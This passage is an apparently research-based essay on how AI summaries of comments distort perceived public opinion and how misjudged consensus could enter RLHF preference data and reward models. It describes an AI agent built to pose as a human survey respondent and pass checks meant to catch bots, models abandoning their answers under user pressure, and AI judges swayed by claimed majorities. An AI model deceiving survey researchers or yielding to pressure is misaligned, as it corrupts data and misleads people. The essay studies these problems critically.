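estimate − public = (comments − public) + (summary − comments) + (estimate − summary)

Suppose 50% of a town supports a bypass, 60% of the public comments support it, an AI summary of the comments implies 75% support, and a reader of the summary guesses that 70% of the town is in favor. The reader's guess is 20 points too high. The comments overstate the town's support by 10 points, an error that would exist without any AI. The summary adds another 15 points, and the reader guesses 5 points lower than the summary implies.

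### Which opinions a summary covers

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of how well summaries match comments. The researchers asked 300 Americans for a written opinion on each of ten subjects, including tariffs, tipping and refugees. They then had 18 AI models summarise the opinions in sets of 10 to 300.

To find out what people consider a representative summary, the researchers recruited another 4,500 participants. Each wrote an opinion on one of the subjects and then rated, on a five-point scale, how well a summary reflected it. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these ratings and used it to score how well each summary reflected each opinion that went into it. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 equals one point on the participants' five-point scale.

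The best summariser (GPT-5 Mini) averaged 0.62 across representativeness and three other qualities, and the worst averaged 0.55, a difference of just over half a rating point. Scores rose as models were given more opinions, then levelled off at about 100.

The researchers also examined minority opinions, which they defined in two ways. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked contributors whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes received lower representativeness scores from every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs (about two thirds of a rating point) and about 0.02 on AI.

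Asking people whether they hold a minority opinion measures their estimate of what others think, and those estimates are often wrong. One contributor who was counted as a minority had written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, as had many others. In a case of pluralistic ignorance, most people in the majority would say they were in the minority. The result therefore shows that summaries do worse at reflecting the views of people who *feel* outnumbered. The researchers suggest that such people express themselves less confidently, which makes their opinions easier to overlook.

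For the second definition, software searched for opinions that differed in meaning even from the texts most similar to them. Across all ten subjects, these unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest, and the gap was similar for all 18 models. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001, so the size of the group doesn't explain it. The two definitions mostly identified different people. On tariffs, only 9% of the opinions that met either definition met both.

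Neither method identified the smaller camp. The software searched separately among people who thought the tariffs would do good, harm or something in between, so it found unusual reasons on every side. One contributor liked tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. A short summary has to omit some such reasons, and a reader who only wants to know how many people favour tariffs loses little. The study is good evidence that summaries neglect unusual arguments, but it doesn't show that they understate the number of people in the smaller camp.

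The scoring could not have revealed a wrong count, since it depends on whether each contributor's own view appears in the summary. A summary that gives two sentences to each side may satisfy both camps even if one is four times the size of the other. The predicted scores also correlated only moderately (about 0.5) with people's actual ratings of representativeness. The scoring model may have marked down unusual opinions partly because its training data contained few like them, and the random comparison doesn't rule that out.

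The results on comment order are more reassuring. For the two summarisers tested, how well a summary represented a comment neither rose nor fell with the comment's position among 500 or 1,000 comments. A position effect would matter on platforms that feed comments to a model by date or popularity, because the first ones could get the most attention.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of summaries favoured the beginning of the source text. But the models were given one long review or interview at a time, and people often put their main point first. The editor who handled an earlier submission of the paper made the related objection that summarising would be pointless if every part of an interview mattered equally.

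### Choosing the posts and condensing them

The models in the deliberation study received every opinion in a set. On a large platform, an AI may first select which posts to summarise, and this selection can also introduce bias. Researchers studied the two steps separately on Weibo, a leading Chinese social platform that publishes AI summaries of users' posts, by comparing the emotions in all the posts, the posts the AI had selected and the finished summaries.

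The AI tended to select positive posts, and its summaries were more positive still, so both steps made public feeling look more positive than it was. The two steps need different fixes. Suppose that 40% of all posts are positive, 50% of the selected posts are positive, and the summary gives the impression that 65% are. Telling the AI to summarise more neutrally could remove at most the last 15 percentage points. Removing the other 10 would require the platform to choose posts differently, for instance at random.

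The researchers also tested whether the summaries affected the mood of later posts. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between cases with and without an intervention. The summaries alone had no significant effect. This is somewhat reassuring for the platform, but the mood of later posts doesn't measure what users believe about other people's views. Users could think everyone else was delighted and still complain themselves. Positive emotion also doesn't necessarily indicate support, since people can oppose a policy in a cheerful tone.

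AI summaries can make a text sound worse as well as better. Alessa and colleagues had models summarise 1,000 electronics reviews and 1,000 media interviews, then used GPT-4o mini to classify each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Across all the models, the summary's class differed from the original's in 26% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of the changes for four models. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. For GPT-3.5 and two Llama models, favourable and unfavourable changes were about equally common, at 6% to 8% each. Only Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, had a clear lean, with 24% of its summaries less favourable than the review and 11% more favourable.

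Some of these changes may be mistakes by the classifier. When the researchers tested it on 500 reviews, it agreed with the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors on a review and on its summary, about 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of pairs would seem to differ even if no summary had changed anything. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models had roughly that rate for product reviews. The errors are probably not independent, because hard-to-classify reviews tend to have hard-to-classify summaries, so the rate of false alarms should be lower than 15%. Still, the 26% looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

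A referee pointed out that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarise so many texts, so what matters is whether the AI's errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to publish summaries, but it doesn't settle whether readers would be better off with a journalist's summary or skimming a few comments themselves.

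### What readers lose without numbers

An error-free summary can still give readers almost no information about how many people hold each view. Suppose a council receives 100 comments on a bypass, 80 for it and 20 against, and an AI summarizes them as "Some residents support the bypass, while others oppose it." That sentence is true, but it would also be true if the split were 55 to 45 or 20 to 80.

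What a reader can learn from the sentence follows from Bayes' rule:

chance of a split after reading ∝ chance before reading × chance that the summariser would use these words for that split

If the summariser would use the same words for every split, the last term is constant and the reader's beliefs don't change. Someone who guessed 50% before reading the summary still believes 50% afterwards, 30 points below the true share of comments. Readers may do worse if they assume that people normally write "some" and "others" when opinion is fairly even, because they would then lower even a good initial guess of 75%. This is *false balance*, in which a lopsided debate looks evenly matched.

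Adding the word "most" to a summary can correct much of the reader's error. A reader of "Most residents support the bypass" knows that support is above half. If they consider every level above half equally likely, their average estimate is 75%, only 5 points too low. Amazon's summaries often lack even a word like "most". In the example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary attributes one remark about a camera to "one customer" and most of the rest to "customers", without indicating how many.

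Readers could also ignore the summary and read a few comments. An estimate from five of the 100 comments, drawn at random, would be off by 13 points on average, less than half the error of the reader who stayed at 50%. But about a third of these readers (0.8⁵) would see no opposing comment, whereas everyone who reads the summary learns that opponents exist. Real websites rarely show comments at random, so skimming them is probably less accurate.

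An exact percentage solves the problem only if the commenters resemble the public. In a town that is evenly divided over the bypass, 80% of comments will be in favour if supporters are four times as likely as opponents to comment. The table shows how many percentage points readers' estimates of support in the whole town would be off by. It assumes that readers of the sentence stay at 50% and that readers of the percentage use it as their estimate.

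| True support in the town | Error after reading "some support, others oppose" | Error after reading "80% of comments support" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | +30 |

In the divided town, the vague sentence does better, but only by luck. The percentage describes the comments correctly in both towns, but readers can't tell from it which town they live in. Someone who suspected the commenters were unusual and guessed 65% would be wrong by 15 points in either town. To guess more accurately, readers need to know who commented or see a proper survey alongside the percentage.

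### Percentages and narratives in online threads

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested both kinds of summary with 144 participants, who read simulated discussion threads. One kind described the arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, also titled *Narratives and Perspectives*, the participants were American, and GPT-4.5 wrote the comments in the six Reddit-style threads, some of which were civil and others toxic.

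Seeing the percentages made participants conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised threads seem balanced, and participants who saw them changed their opinions less.

The 80–20 example would predict both results. People who know that 80% of commenters agree can be swayed by that majority, while people who think a thread is evenly split have no majority to follow. But opinion change alone can't confirm this explanation. If participants had already noticed which side was larger, the percentages might have added social pressure without teaching them anything. A written summary might have weakened the majority's influence by presenting the other side's arguments well. A cleaner test would be to ask participants what share of commenters held each view, then check whether their estimates explain the changes in opinion.

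People who conform to a percentage haven't necessarily been misled. Participants who moved toward a real majority in the thread were responding to accurate information about it, even if they gave it too much weight. The danger is that people in the divided town would move toward a majority that exists only among commenters. If enough of them did, support in the town would rise toward the 80% that the summary seemed to report.

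The threads also did not represent the opinion of any population, although a participant could still be wrong about the balance of a thread. Govers and colleagues therefore provide evidence about the last term in the formula for a reader's total error, the step from summary to estimate, but not about how far readers generalise from commenters to their country.

### Reviews that changed from negative to positive

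The most widely reported result on AI summaries is about shopping. Alessa and colleagues asked people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios after reading either a customer's review or an AI summary of it. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original. Alessa and colleagues describe this as being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 31 percentage points, which means participants were 60% more likely to say they would buy after reading a summary.

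These figures come from extreme cases, which UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains the researchers chose deliberately, so they do not describe ordinary summaries. In their reply to the referee, Alessa and colleagues say that the original reviews were neutral or negative and that the AI had wrongly made them positive. For the four models in the earlier version of the paper, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that way. If each such change added 31 percentage points to the chance of a purchase and no other change had any effect, AI summaries would raise purchases by about 0.04 × 31, or 1.2 points. But other changes presumably have effects too, and summaries played down praise more often than they invented it, so the overall effect on sales could be negative.

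The result is also a little less certain than its test statistic suggests. If the two groups were of similar size, a chi-squared value of 78 implies about 700 choices, or ten for each of the 70 participants. The test treats these choices as independent, although someone who likes gadgets may say yes to most of them. The 31-point difference would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for repeated answers from the same person. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the altered summaries, and the researchers analyzed that result with a model suited to repeated answers.

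The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence about public opinion. Each summary condensed one person's review, so no one had to judge how many customers liked the product. The experiment shows that readers act on a summary's tone when they haven't seen the original. Summaries need to have this effect to mislead people about one another, but someone can buy a headlamp after one positive review without believing that most customers like it.

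Wang and colleagues tested a more typical situation, in which participants saw both a summary and some of the reviews. They showed 278 Americans a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the description first, then Amazon's AI summary and several reviews, in either order. At each stage they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers also reworded real summaries to reverse their tone, so that they could show participants summaries that conflicted with the reviews.

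The order in which participants saw the summary and the reviews mattered most. The summary had more influence when it came first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only reviews could displace a first impression. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. This suggests that people can correct for a misleading summary if they read what it summarises. Amazon and many other sites place the summary first, where it has the most influence, and people who read no further don't see the reviews that could correct it.

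Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had affected them more. People's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to how much summaries influence them. Only a small share of Americans told Pew that they trust search summaries a lot, but the rest may still be influenced by them. Wang and colleagues, though, again measured what participants themselves thought of a product, not how satisfied they thought other customers were.

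### Search summaries and the comments that follow

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved readers' attitudes toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with seeing no summary. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced people's intention to act and their support for related policies, though by slightly less. Summaries that stressed benefits had no significant effect on either.

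Harm-focused summaries had a stronger effect on attitudes, but not on policy support, when they were placed at the top of the page instead of in the middle. Benefit-focused summaries were more persuasive to people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI.

This large, preregistered experiment shows that search summaries can change minds. But the summaries described the benefits and harms of something, not how many people believed in them, and the experiment measured people's own views. Persuasion could still shift their estimates of others' views through false consensus. If a summary persuades an extra 6 readers in 100, and readers give their own answer a weight of 0.2 when they guess what others think, their average estimate of public support rises by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. That is small compared with the 30-point error that a vague summary of comments can leave in place, so evidence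 of persuasion is a poor guide to how badly summaries mislead people about what others believe.

Summaries can also change what people write next. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments. With AI summaries, participants wrote better comments that were not systematically more toxic or negative. But they engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summaries.

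The drop in engagement may be compatible with the result of Govers and colleagues, whose AI tools had no significant effect on willingness to engage, because the two outcomes differ. People may be as willing as ever to join a discussion in principle but not bother once a summary has told them what everyone said.

Both of Heseltine and colleagues' findings matter for later readers because the next summary will draw on the new comments. If the people who stop commenting have mild opinions, a larger share of the comments will come from people with strong ones. If those who do comment adopt the summary's account of the debate, their comments will repeat its omissions. A check that compared the next summary with those comments would then find a close match. This process resembles how small edits to single posts can accumulate in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, or how details disappear when one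 AI retells another's text.

How serious this is depends on what commenters borrow from the summary. If an opponent of the bypass picks up the phrase "traffic relief" and argues that the road won't provide it, readers would still count that person as an opponent. Readers would misjudge opinion if commenters dropped an objection because the summary hadn't mentioned it, or softened it because the summary made them feel outnumbered. A platform could test for this by withholding summaries from a random group of users and comparing the positions and arguments in the two groups' comments.

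## How misjudged consensus could enter the data that aligns models

Comments that people write after reading an AI summary become material for the next summary. Developers also train the models themselves partly on people's judgements, so mistakes about what others think could similarly enter two kinds of training data. *Preference data* record which of several AI answers people consider better. *Norm data* record what people consider acceptable, through surveys, labelled examples or public input.

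### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The most common way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare several answers from a model. If more than one person rated the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

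Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Diverging Preferences* (2024):

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the reward scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(70/30), or 0.85. If other raters then choose A only because they think everyone else would, and the recorded share rises to 80%, the difference grows to 1.39. The developer can't tell why it grew, because sincere and conforming choices are recorded the same way. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the two answers and a label for the preferred one.

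Developers also use AI models in place of human raters. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model judges answers by them. In a variation, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as a representative sample of the public, chooses the principles. Members of that group could misjudge one another's views too, and a single principle affects many comparisons. If a principle refers to what most people find acceptable, the AI judge has to estimate public opinion and may repeat the public's own mistakes about it.

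Whether conformity damages the data depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes raters who apply the designers' judgement to new cases from raters who provide independent evidence or represent the public. The designers of OpenAI's InstructGPT said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Raters who set aside their own opinions on that project were doing their job, but the same behaviour would spoil data meant to show what the public thinks.

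### Raters who follow a supposed majority

People are more likely to conform when they don't hold their own judgement firmly, and this may often be true of raters. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, though some probably noticed something, since 40% showed some form of awareness during or after the task.

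Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often form an opinion on the spot when a question is unfamiliar or concerns values, but that their preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. Raters' beliefs about what most people think are therefore likely to influence them most on the contested questions where developers most need to know what people really think.

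The nearest evidence on conformity among raters comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In this study, 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations, with five people labelling each quotation. The quotations in the main test concerned health and vaccination in New York. When raters saw no suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for the same quotations. When other raters could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of quotations given one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Raters who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

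These raters followed an AI, not a majority of people. They may have thought the suggestions were correct without considering whether they were popular, and nobody asked them how they expected others to answer. It is therefore an inference that misjudging what others believe would change a rater's preference labels, supported by evidence that people conform in other settings, as the men at Princeton did.

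In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether a claimed majority sways AI judges. They gave the judges pairs of answers and added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse one. They tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, and seven ordinary language models. The claim biased five of the eight decision models but none of the five language models from 2026. The decision models cost far less to run, so developers may be tempted to use them even though they are more easily swayed.

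A judge that resists a sentence about a majority may still yield to other social pressure. Wu tested 15 somewhat older models by pressing them to abandon a choice they had just made. Among the 13 with clean results, the median model gave in 91% of the time. That pressure came from the person in the conversation, not from a claim about a majority, so the two experiments test different weaknesses.

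Using several AI judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among judges did not reliably improve accuracy, because their errors were not independent. Five independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives only 82%. A developer who treats the panel's agreement as five separate opinions makes the same mistake as a reader who counts one person's repeated comments as several supporters.

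### Asking or paying for the typical answer

Some instructions require raters to estimate what others think, as in Coyne's example of asking whether most people would find an answer offensive. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), researchers asked people labelling images to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. This can produce more representative labels when people know one another's views well, as they probably do for pictures of everyday objects. When they misjudge one another's views, the labels record their estimates instead of their own views, and in the climate survey the two differed by 26 points.

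Payment can have the same effect without any change in the question. Suppose a firm pays each rater a bonus *b* for matching another rater chosen at random, and answering honestly is worth *h* to the rater. Someone who supports a proposal, and thinks a share *q* of the others will say yes, does better by saying no if

(1 − 2*q*) × *b* > *h*

On the street from the first section, 70 of 100 households wanted speed bumps, but supporters guessed on average that only 45 did. If every supporter guesses 45 and the bonus is $1, saying no raises their expected bonus by 10 cents. If they all value honesty at less than that, they will say no, as will the opponents, and the firm would record no support for a proposal that 70% favour. Everyone would earn the bonus, and the perfect agreement would make the data look excellent. If supporters knew the true figure, they would expect a larger bonus for answering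 honestly.

Real payment schemes usually differ from this one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes checks against experts as the industry's main method of quality control today. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose paying raters a bonus based on test questions whose answers are highly certain. Raters are unlikely to misjudge how others would answer such questions. But Liu and colleagues recommend making the test questions resemble ordinary ones, so a cautious rater might give the answer they think is expected on every question, though the study did not test this.

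Raters could also misreport their preferences to influence the finished model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites research showing that standard RLHF works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it is ranked above. Under that rule, voters can help their favourite by ranking its most popular rival last. They choose which rival to rank last based on what they think other voters want, so a perception gap could change their votes. This result is about incentives, and it matters only if raters care how the model turns out.

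### How filtering makes a majority look unanimous

Data can also exaggerate consensus even when every rater answers honestly. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters had opposing preferences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. More than three quarters of the disagreements they sampled involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Most were differences of taste or interpretation rather than mistakes a developer should remove.

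Developers often keep only the choice that most raters made, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer blunt answers to tactful ones, and a developer collects ratings on many similar pairs. The table shows what the reward model would learn if each rater answered independently.

| What the developer keeps | Share of labels favouring blunt answers | Difference in scores |
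|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three raters | 78% | 1.29 |
| Majority of five raters | 84% | 1.64 |
| Only pairs on which five raters agree | 98.6% | 4.24 |

These steps also magnify errors that raters have already made. If conformity had lowered the share favouring blunt answers from 70% to 45%, taking the majority vote of five raters would lower it further, to 41%, and keeping only the pairs on which all five agreed would lower it to 27%.

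Keeping every rating does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted similarly strong preferences whether raters had agreed or disagreed, even when trained on every individual rating. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to predict each rater separately were more accurate for people who agreed more with other raters. The models were not significantly more accurate for people who had given more ratings, so collecting more data from people with unusual opinions may not help.

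Removing inconsistent raters can also change which side has the majority. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent answers had been random noise around the same average, removing them should have moved the averages much less. They may have come from people who found the task confusing in a particular way, or from people whose real opinions differed from the rest. A developer who removes these answers without checking could discard genuine minority opinions along with the noise.

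### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

Clicks and likes are cheaper to collect than paid judgements, but people often see how popular something is before they respond to it. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of this on a large news-discussion site. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of some comments in a set of 101,281, which let them compare comments of similar quality. As Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), seeing earlier ratings changed later ones, so the ratings a comment happened to get early on affected its final rating.

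MIT News reports that the next viewer was 32% more likely to rate a comment positively if the researchers had raised its score. This increase is relative, so if 5% of viewers would normally rate a comment positively, about 6.6% would do so after its score was raised. Comments with raised scores ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Lowering a score also attracted more negative votes, but other users more than offset them with positive ones. Herding on this site therefore inflated ratings. It appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics or general news.

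The experiment is strong evidence about ratings, but it doesn't show that raters privately agreed with the ratings they gave. The effect came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting. Some voters may have wanted to join in, while others took the score as a sign that a comment deserved a second look.

*Culling the herd* (2016), a set of experiments on a video-on-demand service, suggests that ratings are more robust to herding when customers have enough outside information to judge a product for themselves. Popularity can also affect clicks by changing where a product appears in a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared how people and AI agents chose songs, and found that people had a far stronger preference for songs near the top of the list than most of the AI models did. When a site lists its most popular songs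 first, some people who seem to be following the crowd may only be choosing the songs they can see without scrolling.

Developers do train reward models on this sort of feedback. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), researchers combined users' likes, shares, skips and viewing into scores, then trained a reward model to predict which kinds of content people would want next. Their model guides recommendations and doesn't decide what is morally acceptable. Nobody has measured how much of its training signal came from herding.

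### AI answers counted as human ones

A survey or rating task may also record answers from a machine. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete entire surveys as an invented person. It remembered its earlier answers, typed at a human pace and made spelling mistakes suited to that person's education. It failed only ten of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch inattentive or automated participants.

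Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 biased AI responses would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls averaged about 1,600 participants. The race was very close, so most survey results would be harder to overturn. An attacker would also have to get the agents into the survey panel.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object mainly to that last step. They point out that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One member of the team works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

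Estimates of how often either happens vary widely. In a mid-2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) recorded how participants typed and pasted their answers. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. A larger study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detection tool made no mistakes in a test on 249 surveys. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result.

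The studies partly measured different things. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, even if they only wanted help with grammar. Prolific's tool looked for surveys that a chatbot might have completed. Neither figure is a good guide to the end of 2026, because agents that can operate a web browser were not yet widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data.

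If a share *a* of answers come from AI with no human opinion behind them,

recorded share = (1 − *a*) × share among people + *a* × share among AI answers

Suppose 70% of people hold a view, but 95% of AI answers express it because models give too many typical answers. If *a*, the share of recorded answers that come from AI, is 8%, recorded support would be 72%, rising to 91% if *a* is 83.7%. These are worst cases for the two rates, since many of the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot may have used it to express their own opinions.

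Researchers don't always remove the AI-written answers they find. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and 13.6% of those 44 had kept them without special treatment. None of this research sampled the people who rate answers for major AI developers. Those raters may face closer supervision, or they may use chatbots more because they work with them all day.

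### Why bad labels can be hard to notice

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts raters' choices correctly. To test whether this check would reveal bad labels, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a share of the training data. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. Errors did far more damage when the two answers were similar in quality, which is presumably also when raters are most open to influence.

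Wu introduced most of these errors at random and tested the models on separate, unaltered labels. Conformity would instead push many labels in the same direction, and the test labels would normally come from the same raters as the training labels. Learning to predict the supposed majority view would then raise a reward model's test score.

### If the model's mistake comes back as data

In the cases described so far, each error enters the data once. Errors could build up if a model misrepresents public opinion, its users believe it and some of them adjust the ratings that train the next model. Researchers have studied parts of this process separately and found that AI can misstate opinions, raters adopt AI suggestions and reward models learn from bad labels. But nobody has shown that people change their preference ratings to match a chatbot's description of public opinion.

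The following calculation assumes that they do. It is an illustration, and its values do not come from a study. Let *x* be the percentage of people who privately hold a view, *c* the weight that raters give to the support they think it has (conformity), and *d* the number of percentage points that each new model adds to the support in its training data. Then

recorded support = (1 − *c*) × *x* + *c* × support portrayed by the previous model

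portrayed support = recorded support + *d*

In the long run, neither figure changes from one model to the next. Putting the second equation into the first gives

recorded support = *x* + *cd*/(1 − *c*)

portrayed support = *x* + *d*/(1 − *c*)

The table starts with a first model trained on accurate data from an evenly divided public, and sets *d* to 5 points.

| Model | Recorded, *c* = 0.3 | Portrayed, *c* = 0.3 | Recorded, *c* = 0.8 | Portrayed, *c* = 0.8 |
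|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 51.5% | 56.5% | 54% | 59% |
| Third | 52.0% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| Tenth | 52.1% | 57.1% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Long run | 52.1% | 57.1% | 70% | 75% |

With weak conformity, the recorded figure is about 2.1 points too high and the portrayed figure about 7.1 points too high. The portrayed figure's error is not much worse than the 5-point error of a single model. With strong conformity, the errors grow to 20 and 25 points, but only after many generations of models.

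The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues allows a rough estimate of *c*. If a suggested label counts as 100% portrayed support, the rise from 40% to between 81% and 87% closes 68% to 78% of the gap to 100%, which suggests a *c* of 0.7 to 0.8. If we count only labels that all five raters chose, the rise from 8% to between 28% and 38% suggests a *c* of 0.2 to 0.3. Both ranges come from people labelling unfamiliar quotations, and *c* is probably lower for moral questions on which people have firm opinions.

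The calculation also assumes that raters learn about public opinion only from the latest model, that every model errs in the same direction and that developers train each one on entirely new ratings. If raters gave the model's portrayal a weight of only a quarter and otherwise knew the true figure, a conformity of 0.8 would have the same effect as one of 0.2, and the long-run errors would be 1.25 and 6.25 points. If some models overstated support and others understated it, the errors would partly cancel. Including older ratings in the training data would slow the process.

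Private views might also move. Suppose each model shifts them a tenth of the way toward the support it portrays. With *c* at 0.8, the gap between portrayed and private support would settle at about 18 points instead of 25. But private support would keep rising by about 1.8 points with every model until it neared 100%, unless people kept some of their original opinion. As in the model of AI-edited posts, the perception gap would be smaller only because private views had moved toward the mistaken portrayal.

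### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying the whole loop. It proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a false belief becomes hard to dislodge. The paper tests this idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

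In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which users treat as independent evidence. But the report already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns their increased confidence and passes it on. With *n* users, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

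*n* × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A group of 100 users crosses the threshold if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With millions of users, less trust is needed to cross it, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows.

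This outcome is more drastic than the stable error in the calculation above, where raters always give some weight to their true opinion, which keeps pulling the data back toward that opinion. In Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence grows so fast above the threshold that new observations soon have almost no effect.

In the simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, and an authority whose only knowledge came from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and AI models are unreliable at imitating how real people change their minds. The simulation therefore shows that the loop could make opinions converge, but it is weak evidence that this happens among real people.

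The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models trained on newer human data narrow people's thinking, variety should begin to fall faster when a new version arrives. By their main measure, variety did begin to fall faster at all three version changes they could test.

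Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. A new version might also have changed what people used the chatbot for. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call their evidence preliminary.

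Even a firm result would leave most of the loop untested. A user can write about fewer ideas without misjudging what the public thinks, and the study did not include ratings used to train a later model. Nobody appears to have traced a mistaken estimate of public opinion from raters to a model, then to its users and into new ratings. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments by AI companies, or a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for some users. To test this loop, researchers would also have to ask participants what they think others believe, and then use their ratings of answers to train the next model.

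## Collecting preferences when people misjudge one another

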